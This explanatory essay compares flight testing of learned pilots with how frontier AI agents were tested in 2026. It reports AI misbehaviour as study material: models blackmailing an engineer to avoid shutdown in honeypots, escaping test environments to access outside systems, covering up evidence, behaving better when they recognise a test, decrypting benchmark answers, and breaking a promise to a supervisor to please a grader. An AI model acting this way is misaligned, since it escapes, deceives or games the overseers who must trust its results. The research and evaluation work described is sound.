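EASA can approve early applications through special conditions for each project. It initially accepts only supervised learning and excludes Levels A and B, so in principle it could approve applications up to Level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first European approvals by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether EASA has granted any.

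Small drones may get learned controllers before airliners do. The FAA suggests that Level D could be appropriate for systems on a small uncrewed aircraft, even if their failure could lead to loss of control, because a crash would do much less harm. It also wants developers to gain experience on experimental aircraft, which don't have to meet the standards for carrying passengers. A civil version of the X-62A tests might therefore be possible, but it would not certify the learned pilot for ordinary service.

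A learned fighter pilot would fall outside almost all of these limits. It controls the aircraft directly, so a wrong command could be catastrophic and it would probably need Level A. Engineers can check whether a runway image is labeled correctly, but a dogfighting policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data by flying in a simulator, and the data change as the policy improves. A regulator would have to judge the simulator, the reward and the practice opponents instead. Even if all three were excellent, the regulator would have no correct answer to compare with each turn the policy made.

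The operational design domain would be just as difficult, because a fighter's opponent will look for conditions that the designers left out, whereas an airline can simply decide not to land at night. Engineers on the X-62A swapped networks while the jet waited for the runway. Updates under civil rules would be slow, since the FAA requires safety assurance for every new version of a learned system and EASA expects an analysis even when only the processor changes.

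There is one precedent for certifying decisions that nobody wrote by hand, the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The FAA cites it as an existing use of machine learning because its standards replaced hand-designed rules with models of risk. Its developers calculated the decisions by a method related to reinforcement learning. But unlike a dogfighting network, ACAS X uses a table of scores that engineers can examine entry by entry, does only one job, and could be compared with an accepted predecessor, TCAS, in the same encounters.

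Run-time assurance might let a network fly without meeting Level A itself, if a simpler backup system could prevent every catastrophic result. The FAA lists this as a research topic and asks why the backup shouldn't fly all the time if it can guarantee safety. The usual answer is that the backup is safe but can't do the network's job. EASA doesn't relax its requirements for a network merely because it is part of a larger system, so the applicant would have to prove that the backup covers every dangerous mistake. To prevent a landing on a taxiway, for example, the backup would have to reliably tell a taxiway from a runway.

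## Which flight-test practices carry over to frontier AI agents?

A frontier AI agent is a system built on one of the most capable general AI models that carries out long tasks with software tools, such as writing and running code. Like a learned pilot, it gets its behaviour from training, so testers cannot check it against detailed requirements. Six flight-test practices have rough counterparts in how companies and outside evaluators tested such agents in 2026:

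| Practice | Function in flight test | Nearest AI counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged expansion | Keeps early failures harmless | Tests before release; safeguards tied to capability | Carries over with changes |
| Stop criteria | End a manoeuvre without a debate | Thresholds in company safety policies | Unproven |
| Checking tests against real use | Shows how far simulator results apply | Tests that differ from the training data | Carries over with changes |
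| Retesting after changes | Keeps old results from vouching for new software | Tests of each model; regular risk reports | Carries over |
| Independent testers | Report without a stake in the programme | Outside evaluators working inside companies | Carries over with changes |
| Shared incident reports | Let one team learn from another's failure | Voluntary disclosures; a few outside investigations | Unproven |

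### Staged expansion

An AI developer can widen an agent's permissions in steps, much as the X-62A team flew against simulated opponents before flying against a crewed F-16. The agent might start in a closed test environment, then work for the company's own staff, and only later reach the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included a version of this approach in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required.

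Outsiders now test some models before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September on its *Updates* page. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre examine their models before public release.

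An agent's equivalent of a first flight comes weeks or months before public release, when company staff start giving the new model real work. METR argued in January 2025 that this makes pre-release testing inadequate by itself. Its later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

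The test stage also has to be harmless, and for agents it has not always been. Unlike a policy in a flight simulator, which cannot hit a real aircraft, an agent in a badly sealed test environment can reach real computers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their environments. The order of the stages carries over, but developers have to show that the first stage is sealed before they rely on it.

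### Stop criteria fixed in advance

Shield AI set its 1,000-foot separation limit before its agents flew, so nobody had to debate it during a flight. Anthropic similarly committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause even if nobody else did, and it holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* explains that the new version separates Anthropic's commitments from recommendations for the whole industry, which would need governments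 to coordinate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, whereas the minimum altitude in a flight test does not depend on what a rival test team is doing.

The policy still contains thresholds, and one of them, for AI that speeds up AI research, was tested in practice in the autumn of 2026. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

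Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic of how fast the company was improving its models. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

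The main public measurement behind this is an index of benchmark scores, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold was therefore a matter of judgement. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"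 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought in November that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

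Testers can enforce a knock-it-off limit only if their instruments show which side of it the aircraft is on. METR's interval runs from 25% below the threshold to 40% above it. With a floor of 10,000 feet, an equally imprecise altimeter could only place the jet between 7,500 and 14,000 feet. Flight testers with a poor instrument call the stop earlier, and an AI developer could do the same by acting as soon as the top of the interval reaches the threshold of two. The developer would then sometimes act when nothing was wrong, which is a serious drawback if the action is to delay a model.

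Under the build-up approach, a result that does not match the prediction is another reason to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A flight-test team whose prediction was this far off would normally stay at the current test point until it understood why.

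Writing the number down in advance did help, because outsiders could dispute the company's reading of it, and Anthropic changed its public position within a week of METR's report. But the company was declaring that it had met a threshold, while flight testers need a limit that ends the manoeuvre. There is little evidence yet that a threshold will make an AI company stop something it badly wants to do.

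### Checking the test against real use

The racing-drone policies trained without randomization scored best in simulation but failed in the air. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports a similar finding at Anthropic.

The company had earlier placed models in fictional dilemmas and found that some took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers call a test like this a *honeypot*. The model gets a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the score is how often it chooses the unethical option. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 22% of the time, averaged over three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

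The obvious remedy was to train on similar cases. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. They then tried several other training sets. Sizes are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads:

| Extra training data | Size | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
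| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that reason about ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on the honeypots. But training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which put models in a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best on those audits, with 28 times less data, although its training never put the AI itself in a dilemma.

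Released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from those honeypots, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

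The change that helped also looks a lot like the domain randomization used with the drones. The team added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to simple chat exercises. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the honeypot scores improved faster during training, by a small but significant amount. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail.

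The quality of the answers mattered as well as variety. In the last step of preparing the advice data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the trained model did what the test tempted it to do 19% of the time, so training on the same dilemmas with worse answers was almost useless.

A test unlike the training data can expose a model that has merely learned the test, and that part of flight-test practice carries over. But Kutasov and colleagues compared one artificial test with another, which is like trying a flight policy in a second simulator. That misses any error the two simulators share. Comparing two artificial tests would likewise miss a change in an agent's behavior if the agent could tell it was being tested in both.

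A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Anthropic's stated method is to try solutions until one does well on a test kept apart from training. If a team tries twenty training sets and keeps the one that scores best, some of its lead over the others is luck, and after enough rounds the team has fitted its methods to the held-out test as well.

Flight testers check how well simulation predicts real flight by comparing simulated flights with real ones. AI developers could run a new model on a random sample of real tasks before release, record how often it does something it shouldn't, and then measure the same rate after release. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* do not include such a comparison, so they don't measure how well a honeypot score predicts behaviour in use.

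### Retesting after each change

Each new network needs its own test, and this practice applies to agents with very little adjustment. Training on three million tokens, a tiny amount for a frontier model, took Sonnet 4 from 22% to about 1%. An equally small change could presumably make a model worse.

Behaviour can also change without any training. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A tester should therefore treat an agent's instructions and tools as part of the version under test, along with its weights.

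Retesting is easier than it is for aircraft, because testers can run many copies of an agent at once. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of test runs, and testers want to know whether an update has doubled that to 2%. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculation for retrained combat aircraft, each version needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[(0.01)(0.99) + (0.02)(0.98)\big]}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

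runs. At ten engagements a flight, that is 230 flights. For an agent doing short tasks, it is an afternoon's computing. It gets expensive again if each run is a piece of work that lasts a day.

Kutasov and colleagues retested in this way during training. They put four versions of a small model through further reinforcement learning and measured each one repeatedly. They found that the earlier improvements survived, which nobody could have safely assumed beforehand.

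Company practice is a little looser. Under its rewritten policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and models can change in between. The company has dealt with this by stating in advance which later models a report's argument covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that also claimed to apply to future models within a specified scope. The Pentagon's rule for reviewing changed autonomous weapons works much the same way. This arrangement is sensible as long as somebody tests whether each new model is still within that scope.

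### Safety cases

That sabotage report is close to a safety case, the structured argument that British duty holders need before an aircraft flies. A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence a reviewer can check.

The claim that a coding agent is safe for a company's own engineers to use might rest on three others: the agent can't reach systems outside the company, it rarely attempts anything harmful, and a monitor catches such attempts in time. The evidence for these might be, in order, an attempt to break out of the network, a set of honeypot tests, and an exercise in which people try to get harmful actions past the monitor. A reviewer can challenge each part separately. If the honeypots resemble the training data, for example, the second claim loses most of its support and the argument has to rely on the other two.

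In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues argue that AI developers and regulators could use safety cases, which are already common in aviation and nuclear power. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR listed safety cases about alignment (whether a model's aims are the intended ones) among the work it hoped to begin in 2026.

Safety cases have critics within safety engineering. Nancy Leveson warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. For example, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

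A hostile reader is the usual protection against this. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked a substantial speed-up at an earlier stage, and a few months later METR measured such a speed-up. METR (2026) was more favorable in its review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, where it found the evidence generally clearly represented.

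### Independent testers

Like the Pentagon's operational test office, outside evaluators are meant to have no stake in what they test. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", and it also works with SecureBio and Accenture. METR took no payment for its assessment of research acceleration, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

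There is good evidence that outsiders find vulnerabilities insiders have missed, even at large, well-funded companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported the same result after three weeks with OpenAI's internal agent monitoring system.

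The outsiders' conclusions are much harder for anyone else to check. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on that information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

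The reason for the redactions is plausible, and the Air Force gave a similar one for withholding its dogfight results. In both cases the public has the conclusions but not the data. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would at least let Congress examine the data too.

Access also depends on the company's consent. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. Management no longer chooses reviewers alone, but the choice remains within Anthropic's governance.

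Other companies are about to hire outsiders too. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (part of SpaceX) agreed to four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal requirement.

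*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December, each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before there is a minimum standard to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

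The government's own standard for evaluating AI models is not public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that officials had gone through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. In civil aviation, a manufacturer's test data may be confidential, but the rules the aircraft has to meet are public. An auditor's approval of an AI model would mean more if outsiders could read the standard the auditor was applying.

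### Shared incident reports

Learned-pilot programmes are a poor model for sharing safety data. The X-62A team never published how often the safety trips disconnected an agent, though other teams could have used that information. Civil aviation is a better model because independent investigators publish the causes of accidents for every manufacturer to read.

AI companies have started to disclose incidents, and one incident has had an outside investigation. METR carried out what it calls a brief independent investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Its president, Chris Painter, then gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident and patterns across the industry. In July, METR had already proposed which questions such investigations should answer and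 what access they would need.

The disclosures may have had some influence. Mascellino points out that the accord's wording on models that hack systems in unintended ways followed a series of such disclosures. The accord's four layers do not include sharing reports, though the companies did agree to meet regularly about standards and best practices. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but this does not by itself give other developers the details.

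It is too early to tell whether any company has avoided an incident because of another's report. Three companies disclosed that models had escaped their test environments, but the disclosure dates don't show whether the later escapes happened after the first warning. The reports also tend to omit the number of test runs. Four cases at Anthropic could come from a thousand runs or ten million. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more cases than one that doesn't. A useful shared report would give the number of runs, the model version, the agent's permissions, and whether the monitor detected the incident.

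Investigators also need records that the agent could not alter, just as a learned pilot cannot edit the flight recorder. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

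## Where does the comparison with aircraft fail?

Flight testers can write many of a jet's safety limits as numbers, and they can assume that the learned pilot flies the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. People who test frontier AI agents often have neither advantage.

### Limits that depend on meaning

Instruments can measure an aircraft's compliance with an altitude floor, a g limit or a 1,000-foot separation. The worst things a general agent could do can rarely be measured this way. For example, trying thousands of passwords against a server is routine work if the server's owner asked for a security check and a crime otherwise, but the commands are identical in both cases.

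By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. In such an evaluation, the limit on attacking computers has to depend on whose computer it is and who gave permission. A flat ban would be useless because the assigned task can be to attack one.

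A control barrier function slows a jet as its safety margin shrinks, and engineers can calculate that margin in feet, but nobody has a formula for how close an email is to fraud. Developers instead train a classifier, another network that scores requests or answers for danger. They must test the classifier too. Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even a good classifier stops are harmless. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it stops 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

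Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same network with different safeguards, so comparing their scores gives an idea of how much safeguards can reduce performance. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

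Developers can still set firm limits on where an agent acts. They can restrict it to one folder, a short list of websites and a budget of $100, and enforce all three with ordinary software outside the agent. These limits work much like a geofence and are probably the best reply to the problem. But an agent that is allowed to send email can send a cruel or fraudulent one without crossing any of them. Aircraft have this problem too, as the interceptor drone that chased a bird or some other aircraft showed, but harm within the limits makes up a much larger share of the harm a general agent could do.

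### Too many uses for one domain

An operational design domain for a runway system can list the light, weather and speed the system is designed for. But the developer of a general agent has to decide whether to release it before knowing most of what people will ask it to do, which might range from drafting a contract to repairing a database.

Outside testers don't even have a good sample of current use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 333 records of real use for a benchmark discussed below, mostly from public sources and with a large share of coding. They warn that the collection is unlikely to match any one company's traffic.

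The reply is to assess one deployment at a time. Suppose a firm wants an agent to match invoices to purchase orders. It can specify the suppliers, the file types, the one database the agent may read and the largest payment the agent may approve on its own. Testers can then try the agent on a random sample of last year's invoices, which would give them better evidence than the runway researchers got from images of a single runway. A safety case for this deployment could be fairly short.

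That works well for the invoice firm but much less well for a public chatbot or a coding agent that thousands of companies use differently. Even the invoice agent reads text written by strangers, and an invoice might contain an instruction to change the supplier's bank details. A runway system may have to handle bad weather, but weather doesn't contain instructions that the system might follow.

Anthropic asks whether a model behaves the same way in its audits as it would outside them, and a narrow domain also leaves that question open.

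### Models that recognise a test

The altitude-holding network receives eleven numbers, and nothing in its training rewards it for working out whether a flight is a test. A language model is more like a human pilot, who knows when an examiner is on board. Its input covers the whole situation, which can include signs of a test such as implausible names, unusually tidy files or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. Its training data probably also included writing about AI testing.

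The simplest way to measure this is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues recount two results from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

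Another method is to examine the network's internal activity. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used *linear probes*, which make a yes-or-no guess from a weighted sum of that activity. Probes on the open model Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from real ones, and they also correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests.

Li and colleagues simply asked. They showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, each followed by questions such as whether the exchange came from an evaluation. For each model, they chose up to five questions that worked well on a small calibration set. A transcript's score $S$ was the share of answers that called it a test. They then calculated

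$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{test}} > S_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{test}} = S_{\text{real}})$$

which is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Writing style may explain part of this. In a separate experiment, the models gave conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 an average score of 0.41 and those written by Gemini 0.60, although all were real. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, and it measures what they can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted.

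### How recognition biases a result

Suppose a model does something harmful at rate $a$ when it takes a situation for a test, and at rate $b$ when it takes it for real. It recognises a share $r$ of tests, and mistakes a share $f$ of real tasks for tests. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the rates of harm in testing and in use are

$$T = ra + (1-r)b, \qquad U = fa + (1-f)b$$

and the difference between them is

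$$U - T = (r-f)(b-a)$$

If $a$ is 0.1%, $b$ is 2%, $r$ is 90% and $f$ is 20%, testers would measure a rate of 0.29%, but the rate in use would be 1.62%, more than five times as high. Running the test a million more times would only make the estimate of 0.29% more precise.

If a model recognizes a test but behaves as it would have otherwise, $b - a$ in the formula is zero and the test is still fair. The evidence on whether recognition changes behavior is much more mixed than the evidence on whether models recognize tests.

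Some of the evidence is worrying. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice added one line to a honeypot task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 had already recognised the test in some of the runs without the line, the full effect of recognising a test would be larger. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of the other honeypots, but it exploited a loophole in a task from an ordinary benchmark. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

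Other studies found weaker or opposite effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing remarks about a test changes the answers of open-weight reasoning models slightly at most. The direction of the effect can depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests in a safety test 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was of its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the test was of its boundaries. A test could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is.

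Ability scores can also become unreliable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

For the newest models, the public can't quantify $b - a$. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for test awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 or more means that signs of awareness inside the network are linked to a choice the model made. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment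 of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Testers can respond by building tests from real use. One method deletes the last answer from a real conversation and has the model being tested write a new one, so everything the user wrote is genuine. But another model wrote the earlier answers, and Li and colleagues found that that model still affected the scores even after they had replaced the last nine messages. The method is also harder to use for an agent whose next step would be to pay a real bill.

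### Training a model to please its grader

A learned pilot can exploit a badly written reward, as Lockheed Martin's agent did when extra health in training led it to put off damage. But the altitude network has no information about who is scoring it, so it would keep such a habit wherever it flew, and a pilot on board could notice. A language model can learn the more flexible strategy of working out what its *grader* (the program that scores its answers) rewards and providing that.

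In one example, researchers asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Examples like this don't show how common the tendency is. Normally the grader rewards what the developer wants, so a model that cares about either one gives the same answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers some feature $f$, such as a particular style of code, and a developer that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

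$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the copy's work shows the feature, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the developer. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict is necessary because a model that learned only that the grader likes a style might assume that users like it too, and adopt it to please them.

The most important test involved a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

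| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so chance explains only a few points of these gaps. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished.

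The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. One of these, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained by Redwood Research, cheats on coding tests. Its average grader gap on one style feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The method was less reliable on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

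The o3 figures come from a single training run and from versions that had no safety training, so they do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were mostly short pieces of programming. In their technical paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues report that they had to adjust the documents and training extensively to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the method had failed.

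Still, the finding undermines a basic assumption of testing. Let $A$ be a model that does what its developers intend and $S$ one that seeks its grader's approval. After a pass, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{pass})}{P(S \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid A)}{P(\text{pass} \mid S)}$$

If both kinds of model would pass a test 99% of the time, a pass doesn't change the odds of which kind is being tested. Testers need a situation in which the two would behave differently, and Højmark and colleagues showed that testers can sometimes create one by planting beliefs in the model. This is the best available answer to the problem, though it may stop working if future models can detect the planted beliefs.

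### Where AI evaluators have the advantage

AI evaluators can plant opposite beliefs in two copies of the same system, which no flight tester can do to a human pilot. They have several other advantages, some of which even testers of learned pilots lack.

Testers can often run the real software before release. A flight simulator can get propeller wash or a slow motor wrong, but a coding agent can be tested in the same terminal, with the same tools, that customers will give it. Testers still have to use the whole product, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how easily they can miss part of it. When a safeguard flagged a task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Developers who used Claude Fable 5 through its programming interface got a refusal for the same task. Two careful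 evaluators could therefore publish different scores for the same model, each correct for the product they tested.

Comparisons are easier with models because testers can copy them, whereas the Air Force has only one X-62A. For the coding-style tests, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 variants of o3 at each of four stages of training, or 144 in all, and ran each through many tasks. Testers can also save an agent's files and conversation just before a bad decision, change one sentence and rerun it a thousand times. But these measurements can be expensive, which is why peralice tried only one change of wording. Repetition also doesn't help when the model can detect that it is being tested.

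An agent's written reasoning can show why it did something, whereas a learned pilot leaves only its inputs and commands. Some of the o3 versions wrote openly about what a grader would reward. But written reasoning is not reliable evidence. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used the hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. The difference was 65 points in a smaller model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned a test in agent scenarios, so their reasoning would offer little evidence of whether they recognized one.

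**Internal activity** gives testers a way to estimate $b$, the rate of harm when a model thinks a situation is real. They find a direction $v$ in the network's activity that goes with recognising a test, and push the activity $x$ away from it while the model works:

$$x' = x - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers did this to a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then acted as it would in ordinary use. Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the result: when Anthropic suppressed some features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more.

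Outside evaluators usually can't do this because it requires access to the network's internals. The push may also change more than the model's representation of whether it is in a test. If it also makes the model worse at detecting suspicious content, the model might misbehave for that reason alone, and the estimate of $b$ would be too high. Testers can partly check for this by pushing equally hard in random directions and seeing whether the model misbehaves just as much.
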